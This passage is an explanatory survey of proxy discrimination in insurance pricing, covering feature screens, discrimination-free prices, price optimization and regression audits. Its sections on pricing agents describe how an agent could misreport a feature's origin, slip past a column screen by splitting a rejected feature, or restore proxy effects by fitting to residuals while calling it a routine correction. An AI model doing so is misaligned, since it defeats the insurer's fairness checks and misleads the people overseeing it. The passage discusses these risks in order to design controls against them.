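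The test does not use claims data, so it measures what Tschantz calls capacity rather than the proxy effect. In the invented population, 80% of people with a long commute and 80% of people with the email provider belong to group 1. Both features have a strength of 4, so the test treats them identically, although a long commute raises costs and the email provider doesn't. Sharma chose this approach so that a result would apply to a feature in any model. Leaving out claims data makes the test useful for deciding which columns need a closer look, but a poor basis for removing them automatically.

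Sharma suggests that companies could set the threshold B by looking at features that experts have already accepted, such as credit scores. This would be practical but could build past mistakes into the threshold. The Federal Trade Commission found that credit scores had a partial proxy effect, and a threshold set to allow them would also allow other features that were just as revealing.

The test also needs data on the protected attribute, but many companies have only estimates based on surnames and addresses. Suppose the estimates give every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%. A range where the true share is 95% would then appear to have a share of 86%, so the test would miss it at a 95% threshold. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to compensate, but the correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature. That assumption fails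 for zip codes if the estimates come partly from addresses, so an insurer would need better data to screen location reliably.

### Adjusting a column instead of removing it

Removing every flagged feature could discard useful information. Sharma's alternative is an adjuster, a second model that changes the flagged feature's value for each customer:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

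The software chooses the function g to minimize the largest group share in any range, with a penalty for large changes. It needs the protected attribute to find g, but not to apply g to new customers.

Sharma tested this on census data from California by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was a weak proxy for the racial category "some other race", which covered about 12% of people. Among people without a high school diploma, the share was at least 29%, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3. Removing education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Depending on the penalty, one version of the adjuster preserved 51% to 89% of the accuracy that removal would have lost.

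| Version of the education feature | Largest group share in any range | Gain in AUC over removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 0.0091 |
| Moderate adjustment | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Heavy adjustment | 14% | 0.0052 |

Adding random noise worked much worse. Enough noise to reduce the largest share to 20% wiped out the whole gain in accuracy.

The adjuster has a serious weakness, because the final model still receives the other features and can use them to undo the adjustment. Suppose an insurer adjusts the email variable by subtracting the commute variable, giving z − x. In the invented population, exactly half of the customers with each value of z − x belong to group 1, so the adjusted feature reveals nothing about anyone's group. But the model with both variables charges

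412 + 188x + 88z = 412 + 276x + 88(z − x)

If a model is fitted to the commute and the adjusted email variable, each customer's price will therefore be the same as before. The entire proxy effect remains, even though the email variable now passes the strictest possible screen.

Sharma's adjuster is more complicated than a subtraction, but a flexible model could learn to reverse much of it. This may explain some of the accuracy that the adjusted features preserved. Sharma claims only that the adjuster prevents a single feature from revealing more about the group than the rest of the data already does, which is not enough for an insurer that wants to remove proxy effects from its prices.

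### Columns that pass alone and fail together

Sharma also acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and together still reveal the group. In the invented population, a long commute and the email provider each have a strength of 4, so a customer with both has odds of 16 to 1 of belonging to group 1, or a 94% probability. Each variable alone reaches only 80%, so both pass a screen with B = 10, which has a threshold of 91%. The model then uses them together, even though the combination exceeds that threshold.

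A stricter screen only increases the number of variables needed. If variables are unrelated within each group, their strengths multiply:

| Strength of each variable | Number needed to exceed a combined strength of 10 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 13 |

Real variables overlap, so more of them would usually be needed. But some combinations reveal more than this multiplication suggests. In the earlier example, paying monthly and driving an older car each revealed nothing alone, but the feature that combined them had a strength of 4.

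In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson developed a way to search a fitted model for a mixture of variables that is closely associated with the protected attribute and has a large influence on the prediction. The mixture can include all, part or none of each variable's contribution to the prediction. They measure association by squared correlation, and influence by the mixture's variance as a share of the prediction's variance. In the invented population, the commute and the email provider each have an association of 0.36 with the group, but an equal mixture of the two has an association of 0.53.

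Yeom and colleagues applied this to a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables. The single variable most closely associated with racial makeup had an association of 0.73. The software found a combination of 58 variables with an association of 0.85, and the variance of that combination was about a third of the variance of the model's predictions. In an approximation of a Chicago police model with only eight inputs, the software found only weak proxies for race. These results are consistent with the idea that a short list of carefully chosen inputs leaves fewer ways to combine variables into a proxy, though two examples are too few to establish a rule.

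The method could be applied to a GLM, because the logarithm of its price is a sum of separate contributions, but it would not work directly on more flexible machine learning models. Because it looks for association with the protected attribute, it can flag variables that have their own link to cost. Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt one variable with a good justification, but the method still flags a combination if the other variables make it reveal much more about the protected attribute than the exempt variable does.

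### Limiting an agent's inputs

An insurer could apply a permitted list to an agent by giving it only a read-only table of approved columns and a set of approved software packages, with no access to the internet or the company's other databases. The agent could not download census data or join the pricing table to marketing records. To add a column, it would have to ask a person, much as a California insurer has to ask the commissioner.

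For location, the insurer could calculate a few measures itself, such as bands for claim frequency and claim size, and give the agent only those. The agent could not then draw its own territories. The bands could still act as proxies, but a reviewer would have to test only two variables instead of thousands of possible groupings.

Cutting off outside data does not remove what a language model learned in training. An agent could write a list of zip codes into its program and label them "high income" from memory, which would have much the same effect as importing a census table. The insurer could scan the program for long lists of place names or occupations. It could also replace the names with arbitrary labels so that the agent can't use what it knows about them, but then the agent could no longer warn anyone that a column looked like a proxy.

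The agent will still create new features from the approved columns, so the insurer needs a register of them. The software that runs the agent's code should create the register, because an agent might describe a feature's origin incorrectly. Each entry could record:

- the original columns and the code that combined them;
- whether the calculation used past claims, as target encoding does;
- the most revealing value or range for each protected group;
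- how much the feature improved the score when the agent added it.

The environment could then refuse to fit a model that uses any unregistered feature. Bao and colleagues' hospital experiment supports tracing features this way, because their check on origins still worked after they renamed the columns.

A fixed list also makes it practical to test combinations of columns. Twenty columns form 190 pairs, whereas 2,000 form about two million. If each of the 20 columns has ten ranges, each pair has 100 combinations of ranges, and 100,000 policies would average 1,000 per combination. The insurer would have 19,000 combinations to check in total, so it would need a stricter standard of proof to avoid false alarms.

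Larger combinations soon have too few customers to screen this way. The insurer can instead use a second model to predict the protected attribute from all of the pricing model's features, as Ceccon and colleagues did, and screen its predictions as a single feature. With the commute and the email provider, the second model would give some customers a 94% probability of belonging to group 1, which fails the screen at B = 10. A person would then have to decide which variable to remove, because the result does not show that the commute has a real effect on costs and the email provider has none.

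The insurer should limit how often the agent can run the screen. Suppose the agent created a feature that marked customers with both a long commute and the email provider, and the screen rejected it. The agent could replace that feature with the two original variables and pass a test that checks each column separately, even though the model could still identify the group just as well. This could happen without any intent to evade the screen, because the agent normally tries alternatives until one passes. The insurer could run the combined tests outside the agent's search, report only a final pass or fail, and cap the number of attempts.

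Even the strictest limit on inputs does not remove the proxy effects of the variables it permits. If commute length were the only column the agent had, the agent would have nothing to join or combine it with, but the model would still charge $220 for a long commute that adds $100 to the cost.

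## Fitting with the protected attribute and then removing it

An insurer can keep commute length in its model and charge only what a long commute itself costs, but it needs data on the protected attribute. It fits the model with the attribute included, so that no other variable acts as a proxy for it. For each customer, it then averages the model's predictions over the attribute's groups, using the same weights for everyone. Two customers who differ only in the protected attribute therefore pay the same price.

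Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, that correlate with a banned trait. Banning those variables too would remove their proxy effects, but the model would lose their other predictive power. The method removes the proxy effects and keeps the variables. Pope and Sydnor illustrated it with data from a US program that uses statistical profiles to decide which unemployed workers to refer for help finding a job.

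### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give essentially the same procedure as a formula that works with any type of model. With m(x, d) again standing for expected claim cost, the discrimination-free price is

h*(x) = Σ_d m(x, d) × P*(d)

The unaware price averages the same costs but weights them by P(d | x), the mix of groups among customers with that value of x. The weights P*(d) are the same for every x, so a long commute can't raise the price because customers with long commutes are more likely to belong to group 1.

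In the invented population, the expected cost is 400 + 200d + 100x, and the two groups are equally large. Weighting each group by one half gives a price of 500 + 100x.

| Customer | Cost in group 0 | Cost in group 1 | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | $400 | $600 | $440 | $500 |
| Long commute | $500 | $700 | $660 | $600 |

The charge for a long commute falls from $220 to its true cost of $100. Adding the email provider to the model leaves these prices unchanged. Half of all customers have a long commute, so the average price is still $550.

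The method can also raise a charge that is too low. Lindholm and colleagues simulated a health insurer whose female customers and smokers both had higher costs. When 80% of the smokers were men, the unaware price was too low for smokers, because smoking suggested that a customer was male and therefore cheaper to insure. The discrimination-free price for smokers was higher.

### Choosing the weights

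The average price stays at $550 because the effects of group and commute on cost add together in this population. In most insurance models, such effects multiply. Suppose that belonging to group 1 multiplies the expected cost by 1.5 and a long commute multiplies it by 1.25. The four types of customer then cost $400, $500, $600 and $750, and the average is $570. Equal weights give prices of $500 and $625, which average $562.50. The insurer loses an average of $7.50 per customer because long commutes are more common in the costlier group, where they also add more to the cost.

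Lindholm and colleagues suggest making up a shortfall like this by adding the same amount to every price, raising every price by the same percentage, or changing the weights. In this example, raising the weight on group 1 from 50% to 53.3% gives prices of $507 and $633, the same as raising both by 1.3%.

The two corrections match because averaging over the protected attribute changes only the base price in a simple GLM, where the attribute has its own multiplier and does not interact with other variables. The long-commute multiplier, for example, is 1.25 whatever weights the insurer uses in the average. The insurer can therefore publish an ordinary table of multipliers that a regulator can read.

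The choice of weights matters more when the attribute affects some customers more than others. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the groups' actual shares as the most natural weights. But Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, point out that an insurer's current customers may differ from the population a regulator cares about. An insurer that used statewide shares might have to adjust its prices to cover its own customers' claims.

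### Who objects to the remaining gap

Removing the proxy effect does not make the groups pay the same on average. In the original invented population, where costs add, the averages are:

| | Expected cost | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price | Same price for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | $420 | $484 | $520 | $550 |
| Group 1 | $680 | $616 | $580 | $550 |
| Gap | $260 | $132 | $60 | $0 |

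People who think a disadvantaged group should not pay more for insurance will object to the remaining $60. For instance, Group 1 might have longer commutes because landlords near the city center refused to rent to its members, and the price would add to that harm. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to correct for past or present injustice. In a second paper, *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) found that the natural price in one example failed all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups. They called this puzzling and asked for comments on whether the tests are useful for insurance.

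Closing the gap also has a drawback, because the insurer would have to charge less than $100 for a long commute or give a discount for something else common in group 1. Hansen and colleagues show more generally that moving premiums between classes of customers to change group averages can push individual prices further from expected cost.

Insurers may object for the opposite reason. Group 1 now pays $100 less than it costs, compared with $64 less under the unaware price, and group 0 makes up the difference. Long commuters cost an average of $660 but pay $600. If a competitor kept using unaware prices, it could offer short commuters $440 instead of $500 and leave the first insurer with long commuters, on whom it loses $60 each. If only one insurer adopts the method, it takes this risk, but a rule for all insurers would remove much of it.

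### Credit scores in Québec

Côté and colleagues estimated how the method would change real prices in a study of 768,000 Québec vehicles. They treated the customer's credit score as the protected attribute, partly because it correlates with race and income. Québec insurers were using credit scores at the time, so the researchers had the data. They divided customers into a low-score group, about 40% of the total, and a high-score group. They calculated five premiums for every customer, mostly with a flexible machine learning method called LightGBM.

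| Premium | How the researchers calculated it | Difference between low-score and high-score customers |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Predicted claims from all the variables, including the credit score | $117 |
| Unaware | Approximated the best estimate without the credit score | $63 |
| Aware | Averaged the best estimate over both credit groups, with the same weights for everyone | $50 |
| Hyperaware | Approximated the corrective premium without the credit score | $50 |
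| Corrective | Adjusted the best estimate so that both groups had nearly the same spread of premiums | $1 |

The last column uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's premiums would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The aware premium is the discrimination-free price. The corrective premium nearly eliminates the difference between the groups, but only by charging otherwise identical customers different amounts because of their credit scores. An insurer could not do that where the law bans using the score.

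Removing the proxy effect reduces the difference by only $13, from $63 to $50. Using the credit score directly would add $67 to the aware premium's difference, so the unaware model recovered about 19% of the effect a ban would forbid. Côté and colleagues also added the 16 permitted variables one at a time and found that even the full set left a large gap between the unaware premium and the best estimate. This suggests that a short list of variables vetted by actuaries only partly recovers a banned trait. An agent that could construct thousands of features might recover more.

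The effects on some people are much larger than the average. If a regulator banned the credit score and insurers simply left it out, most customers would get a small discount, but Côté and colleagues estimate that a vulnerable minority could be overcharged by 15% to 30%. Using a decision tree, they found that the worst-affected segment was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, who made up 1.6% of the portfolio. Their premiums, calculated without the credit score, were about $70 too high, and their claims averaged about $540. Roughly 82% of them had low credit scores, and the rest paid a similar surcharge because they resembled people who did.

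Someone with property insurance probably owns a home, and home ownership is strongly linked to credit. An agent could easily combine property insurance with driving experience into a feature that looks like a sensible measure of risk.

These estimates have no margins of error, because the study did not account for uncertainty in the five premiums. Some of the most extreme overcharges could therefore come from chance differences between two fitted models. The results concern credit scores, and the proxy effect for race could be larger or smaller.

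### Using race to remove race

This method needs data on the protected attribute, which an insurer may not have. Few insurers have data on religion or sexual orientation, and Lindholm and colleagues note that customers may find questions about such attributes intrusive or answer them untruthfully.

The law can be an obstacle even when the data exist. *Equal Protection under Algorithms* (Dobbie and Yang, 2020) describes a mainstream legal consensus in the United States that using race in predictive algorithms is problematic and may be unconstitutional. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warns that courts may treat methods that use race to make an algorithm fairer as affirmative action. In university admissions cases, courts have increasingly objected to giving race a numerical weight, whatever the purpose.

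Unlike a university that gives applicants points for race, the discrimination-free price treats two otherwise identical people the same. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection also restricts governments, not private insurers. But insurers have to follow state laws, some of which are broad. Texas prohibits rates based "wholly or partly" on race, and someone could argue that a rate is partly based on race if the insurer used race to estimate its multipliers.

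### When nobody may see the true attribute

An insurer can have a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method in which the insurer sends claims and permitted variables to the third party, which fits a separate cost model for each group, averages the models with fixed weights and returns the results. The third party can do this even if it has only a deliberately inaccurate version of each person's attribute.

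Suppose a privacy tool records the wrong group for a random 20% of customers in the invented population, so that nobody can be sure which group a particular customer belongs to. If the third party treated these records as correct, it would charge $188 extra for a long commute, which would leave $88 of the original $120 proxy effect in the price.

It can do better if it knows the error rate. Among long commuters, 68% have a record that puts them in group 1. If p is the true share, then

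0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.68

so p is 80%. Long commuters recorded in group 1 have average claims of $688, and those recorded in group 0 have average claims of $600. Of the first set, about 94% really belong to group 1, compared with 50% of the second. Only true costs of $700 for group 1 and $500 for group 0 fit both averages. The same calculation for short commuters gives $600 and $400, so the charge for a long commute returns to $100.

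Zhang and colleagues developed estimators for both known and unknown error rates. The added noise makes the estimates less precise, so the third party needs data on more customers. The calculation above assumes that errors are equally common among all kinds of customers, which may be true of errors added by a privacy tool but probably not of errors in guesses based on addresses.

### Several attributes and empty combinations

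Insurers usually have to protect more than one attribute. The averaging formula still works, but with two sexes, five ethnic groups and four religions there are 40 combinations, and the insurer needs a cost estimate for each one. It can reduce the number of estimates by assuming that each attribute has a separate multiplier, if that is roughly true.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead look for the smallest change to the insurer's probability model that makes the price insensitive to every protected attribute, so that a slight change in any of them doesn't affect the price. If no such model exists, their method finds one for each attribute separately and combines them into a compromise.

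However, Miao and Pesenti require the new model to keep the same expected cost for customers with the same permitted characteristics. In the invented population, customers with a long commute have an expected cost of $660, so an insurer that priced only by expected cost would still charge them the unaware price. The approach can change only prices that also depend on something besides expected cost, such as the chance of a very large claim, so it does not replace the discrimination-free price.

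Even with one protected attribute, some combinations of its values with other variables may not exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a girls' college. No men attended it, so the insurer cannot observe what a man who had attended would cost. It can either drop the college from the model or assume, without being able to check, that the difference in cost between men and women is the same as at other colleges.

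Agents make this problem more likely because they can build features that almost identify a group. In the invented population, 20% of group 0 have a long commute. If the model used nine more unrelated variables, each as informative as the commute, only one in ten million people from group 0 would have the value typical of group 1 on all ten. A flexible model would have almost no data for estimating what such a person costs to insure.

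### When the model gives the attribute too little weight

The accuracy of the discrimination-free price depends on the cost model behind it. Lindholm and colleagues tested this on simulated health data by fitting a GLM that was too simple to represent the costs of childbirth, which affected only women aged 20 to 40. The resulting prices were inaccurate, but they still met the definition of discrimination-free, which requires only that the insurer average the model's predictions with the same weights for everyone.

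A price can therefore meet the definition and still contain a proxy effect. One common cause is a penalty on large weights, which many machine learning methods use to avoid fitting noise. Suppose an agent fits a model to the invented population using the commute, the email provider and the protected attribute, and adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. The penalty discourages a single large weight on the protected attribute, so the model shifts part of that attribute's effect to the email provider.

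| Fitting method | Protected attribute | Long commute | Email provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| Penalty on all three weights | $156 | $99 | $22 |
| Penalty on the two permitted variables only | $214 | $76 | $0 |

Averaging removes the first column of weights but leaves the other two. With a penalty on all three weights, customers would still pay $22 because of their email provider, even if the insurer followed the method exactly. Exempting the protected attribute from the penalty fixes this here, but makes the charge for a long commute too low.

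### Price optimization after the cost model

After estimating costs, an insurer may also adjust its final prices through price optimization. It estimates how likely each customer is to leave if the price rises, and charges more to those who will probably stay. Lindholm and colleagues describe insurers randomly varying some customers' renewal prices to measure this, then choosing the most profitable prices.

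Suppose the insurer in the invented population starts from the discrimination-free prices of $500 and $600, then finds that users of the email provider rarely shop around and raises their prices by 10%. A long commuter who uses the provider now pays $660, the same as the unaware price. The average price gap between the groups rises from $60 to $96, because 80% of group 1 use the provider and only 20% of group 0 do. The cost model has no proxy effect, but the insurer bases the increase on a pure proxy.

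Many US regulators restrict the practice because it makes prices depend on something other than cost. According to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016), Virginia was the 19th US jurisdiction to warn insurers about it. In October 2026, West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, warned in a bulletin that some insurers selling policies to individuals might be using the practice in the state. Her office lists the bulletin as "Unfair Discrimination in Rating: Price Optimization".

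*Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reports that Hunter did not explain what prompted the warning. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, replied that no US property or casualty insurer does this, and State Farm denied doing it. The bulletin is therefore evidence that a regulator is concerned, but it is not evidence of what insurers are doing.

Côté and colleagues propose subtracting the aware premium from the final price to measure everything an insurer adds after the cost model. They tried this on an altered version of the Québec insurer's prices. The largest additions fell on inexperienced drivers, especially married people and single men. These additions could reflect commercial strategy, limits on how fast prices may change, or the insurer's permitted direct use of credit scores. The measure can identify customers whose prices need an explanation,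 but can't show which of these causes is responsible.

### Building the method into an agent's software

The simplest way to have an agent use this method would be to give it the protected attribute and tell it to average the attribute out at the end, but the agent might use the attribute as an ordinary input instead. In the skin cancer experiment by Richter and colleagues, one agent responded to a request for fairness by using skin tone as an ordinary input.

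A safer design keeps the attribute in a separate system that the agent cannot read. The agent can propose features and model settings, but it has to call a fixed routine to fit the model. The routine:

1. matches each customer to the protected attribute;
2. fits the cost model with the attribute included and exempt from any penalty;
3. averages the predictions with weights that the insurer has set in advance;
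4. returns the averaged prices and a score, but not the attribute or the separate costs for each group.

The score needs to be chosen carefully. If the routine scored the averaged prices against actual claims, the agent would see that they were $60 too low for long commuters and $60 too high for short commuters. It could then fit a second model to the errors of the first, which is a standard way to improve predictions. This would add $60 for long commutes and subtract $60 for short ones, restoring the unaware prices exactly. The agent's score would improve, and it would probably describe the change as an ordinary correction.

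The routine should instead score the full model, with the protected attribute included, before averaging. The email provider doesn't improve that score, so the agent has no reason to keep that variable. The full model also predicts the right cost for each group, so there is no $60 error to correct. The insurer would still have to prevent the agent from changing the prices the routine returns, including through a later price optimization step.

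Some features can carry group differences before the agent calls the routine. Target encoding, for example, replaces each occupation with its average past claims, which partly reflect the mix of groups in it. If some occupations do affect cost, a model that includes the protected attribute will still give the encoded column some weight. People in an occupation that doesn't itself raise costs would then pay more because many of their colleagues belonged to the costlier group. The routine should therefore receive the original occupations and estimate their effects itself, with the protected attribute in the model.

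The routine should also report any feature for which one group has too few customers to estimate a cost. A person could then decide whether to drop the feature or rely on an assumption.

No published experiment appears to have tried this design with a pricing agent. The closest evidence is that Dai and colleagues' FairAgent met the fairness targets its software enforced. But an agent that followed the fitting routine could still produce a proxy effect if it chose a type of model that fitted the costs badly, so the insurer would also have to decide which types of model the routine accepts.

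## Testing finished prices for proxy effects

An auditor can test an insurer's prices without seeing the model's code or knowing how it was built. The auditor submits customer profiles, records the price for each one and compares prices across protected groups. This requires knowing or estimating which group each profile belongs to. The method is the same for a conventional GLM and a model that an agent built. Because it tests finished prices, it also covers adjustments the insurer made after modeling costs, such as price optimization.

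### Two regressions on prices

Conditional demographic parity requires groups to pay the same on average once accepted risk factors are equal. To test this, an auditor fits a regression to the prices:

price = a + gD + cX + r

Here D is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, X stands for the accepted risk factors, and r is what the regression leaves unexplained. The weight g is the price gap between the groups among customers with the same accepted factors.

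A proxy test concerns one particular rating factor, W. The auditor fits one regression without the protected attribute and one with it:

price = a + wW + cX + r

price = a′ + w′W + gD + c′X + r′

The result is the shift, w − w′, the change in the weight on W when D is added to the regression. The Federal Trade Commission made the same comparison for credit scores, but with claims costs rather than prices as the outcome. The invented population of commuters shows that the choice of outcome matters a great deal.

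| Basis of the price | Proxy effect in the price | Parity gap, with commute as the accepted factor | Shift in the weight on commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination-free price | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Commute, D left out | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Commute and email provider, D left out | $176 | $53 | $32 |
| Commute and the protected attribute itself | Direct use | $200 | $120 |

The insurer in the second row charges $220 for a long commute that adds $100 to costs, yet it passes both tests. Its price is exactly 440 + 220x, so once the regression includes commute length, no variation in price remains for the protected attribute to explain. The tests detect the email provider in the third row because group 1 uses it more and the auditor's regressions leave it out. If the auditor added it as another accepted factor, both results would fall to zero.

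A shift in a regression on prices therefore shows that a factor is standing in for group differences elsewhere in the price, but it can't show that the factor's own charge is too high. The auditor needs claims data to test that. A regression on claims that includes the protected attribute gives a long commute a weight of $100, which the auditor can compare with what the insurer charges. This still works for any type of model, but claims are much noisier than prices. With 100,000 policies, the $100 estimate would have a standard error of about $24.

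### Standard errors for prices that never vary

An auditor who finds a gap also has to judge how precise the estimate is. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual calculation is wrong for prices. The ordinary formula for the variances of the weights is

σ̂²(XᵀX)⁻¹

where X is now the table of everything in the regression, including D, and σ̂² is the average squared residual. The formula treats the residuals as random noise, equally large for every kind of customer. But a pricing algorithm normally returns the same price every time it receives the same profile. The residuals come from the auditor's regression being simpler than the insurer's algorithm, and they may be much larger for some customers than for others.

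Suppose an auditor compares 104 minority zip codes with 819 others. The residuals have a standard deviation of 20% in the minority zip codes and 12% elsewhere. The ordinary formula pools the two variances, giving more weight to the larger group, and produces a standard error of 1.4% for the difference between the groups' average residuals. The correct figure is 2.0%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller, more variable group. If the minority zip codes had the less variable residuals instead, the ordinary formula would overstate the standard error.

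Huang and Hooker recommend a formula that uses each profile's own residual:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ [Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ r̂ᵢ² / (1 − hᵢ)²] (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here xᵢ is the list of characteristics for profile i, r̂ᵢ is its residual, and hᵢ measures how unusual its characteristics are. Statisticians have used this formula, called HC3, for decades when the noise in outcomes varies, so an auditor can compute it with standard software. The formula assumes that the profiles are random draws from a larger population, which fits a sample of customers better than a list of zip codes.

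The proxy test needs a different correction, because it compares two estimates. The variance of the shift is

Var(w − w′) = Var(w) + Var(w′) − 2Cov(w, w′)

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice is to treat the two estimates as independent, which drops the last term, the covariance. But both regressions use the same prices for the same profiles, so their estimates rise and fall together. Leaving out the covariance makes the shift look far less certain than it is, so the test rarely detects anything. Huang and Hooker attribute this problem to fixed prices, but it would also arise with random outcomes such as claims, because random variation in a dataset always affects both regressions fitted to it.

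### Making the insurer show that a gap is small

Even with correct standard errors, an ordinary significance test is a poor way to decide whether an insurer passes. The test assumes no gap and fails the insurer only if the data contradict that assumption, so an insurer with few customers can pass because the estimate is imprecise, and one with millions can fail over a gap of 50 cents.

Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators adopted to check that two versions of a drug act alike. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and the insurer passes only if the data show that it is smaller. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. If the whole interval lies outside, the insurer fails. If the interval crosses the margin, the auditor doesn't have enough information and should collect more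 data.

The table applies both approaches to invented results, with a margin of $20.

| 90% confidence interval for the gap | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −$2 to $14 | Pass | Pass |
| $5 to $11 | Fail | Pass |
| −$3 to $27 | Pass | Insufficient information |
| $35 to $55 | Fail | Fail |

Huang and Hooker also give a formula for the number of profiles that an audit needs:

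n ≥ n₀ × SE² × (z₁ + z₂)² / (margin − true gap)²

The auditor gets the standard error, SE, from a pilot study of n₀ profiles. For a 5% risk of passing an insurer whose gap is at the margin and an 80% chance of passing one with the assumed true gap, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.49. If 500 pilot profiles gave a standard error of $12, an insurer with a true gap of $5 would need about 2,000 profiles for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true gap of $15 would need about 18,000. An insurer close to the margin therefore has a reason to reduce its gap as well as to supply more data.

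### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried the tests on ProPublica's Illinois data, which cover 34 companies and 923 zip codes. In the 104 zip codes with mostly non-white residents, the average premium was $482, compared with $356 in the others. That is a difference of 35%, while average losses differed by only 12%. For each company, Huang and Hooker fitted

ln(premium) = a + gD + c₁ ln(average local loss) + c₂(Chicago) + r

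To pass, a company had to keep its gap to no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The ratio between the groups' prices also had to stay between 0.80 and 1.25.

All 34 companies failed the test. Their premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, but the price gaps were so large that the correction did not change any company's result.

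The choice of margin mattered much more. On the price ratio alone, the published confidence intervals imply that 17 companies would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have had insufficient information. The 0.80 figure comes from guidelines on employment discrimination, which apply it to the ratio between the shares of applicants an employer selects from different groups. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out that it has never been a legal rule, even in employment. In pricing, it would let an insurer charge one group almost 25% more than another for the same risk. The dollar result is less sensitive, because 31 companies would still have failed with a margin of 10%.

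The proxy test used average local losses as the suspected proxy. Under the independence assumption, none of the 34 shifts was statistically significant. With the covariance included, the standard errors fell by an average of 92% and all 34 shifts were significant. Huang and Hooker also required a shift of at least 10% of the original weight, a threshold they chose themselves, and 16 companies exceeded it. For Farmers Automobile, the weight shifted by 22%. Including the covariance reduced the shift's standard error from 0.0253 to 0.0022, so the shift went from about 1 standard error to almost 13.

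These results add less to the parity test than they appear to. Under the omitted-variable formula, the shift equals g × δ, where δ now describes how much more common minority zip codes are in high-loss areas. The data cover the same zip codes for every company, so δ is the same for all of them, about 0.09 based on the published figures. Each company's shift is therefore about 9% of its parity gap, so a company with a clear gap will normally also have a clear shift.

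The 10% threshold also produced some odd results. USAA Casualty had a gap of only $35, but the test flagged it because its weight shifted by 11.5%. State Farm Mutual had a gap of $92, but the test did not flag it because its weight shifted by only 7.4%. State Farm's premiums rose more steeply with local losses, so the same kind of shift was a smaller percentage of its weight. A flag also does not identify any factor in a company's rating plan that the company should change, because average local losses are the state's own measure of risk.

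Huang and Hooker present the study as an illustration of their method, not as a finding about any company. The data are for zip codes rather than individual people, and each zip code's minority status comes from the census. The loss figures are averages for all insurers from 2012 to 2014, whereas the premiums are from 2017. The regressions control for only two factors, so other permitted factors could explain part of the gaps. The study is good evidence that the choice of formula can reverse the result of a proxy test, but because it uses ProPublica's data, it can't independently confirm ProPublica's conclusions about Illinois.

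### Estimating race from a name and address

An insurer or regulator that wants to test individual customers' prices usually has to estimate their race. The most common methods are Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) and a version that adds first names (BIFSG). They start with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjust it for the person's first name and location:

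P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′)

In this formula, r is the racial group, s the surname, f the first name and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a given surname are Black and 60% are white. If a person with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents, the probability that the person is Black rises from 40% to 67%. If the person's first name is also twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability rises to 80%.

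The formula assumes that names and location are unrelated within each racial group. This is often untrue, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how these estimates affect an audit. They used records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and gave each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then assigned each voter to the group with the highest BIFSG probability. Of the people assigned to the Black group, 74% had reported being Black. But the method assigned almost a third of all Black voters to the white group.

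If these errors were random, they would shrink the estimated gap, because white people misclassified as Black would lower the Black group's average premium and Black people misclassified as white would raise the white group's. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when grouped by reported race. This mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42.

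This is probably because the method uses location, which also affects the premium. Someone in a mostly Black zip code is more likely to be assigned to the Black group whatever their race, and premiums tended to be higher in those areas. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still too large, at $2.27 by estimated race compared with $1.74 by reported race. The distortion was smaller for Hispanic and Asian voters. It could also be smaller for Black customers in an insurer's own records, because premiums in this dataset varied only by zip code, age and sex.

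An audit that uses estimated race could pass an insurer that should fail or fail one that should pass, and the confidence interval would not reveal the problem because it doesn't account for these errors. Xin and colleagues point to a safer approach, calculating the full range of gaps consistent with the estimated probabilities. Under the three-outcome rule, a range that crossed the margin would count as insufficient information. Better still, a trusted third party could run the audit with customers' reported race and give the insurer only the result.

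### Colorado's draft test

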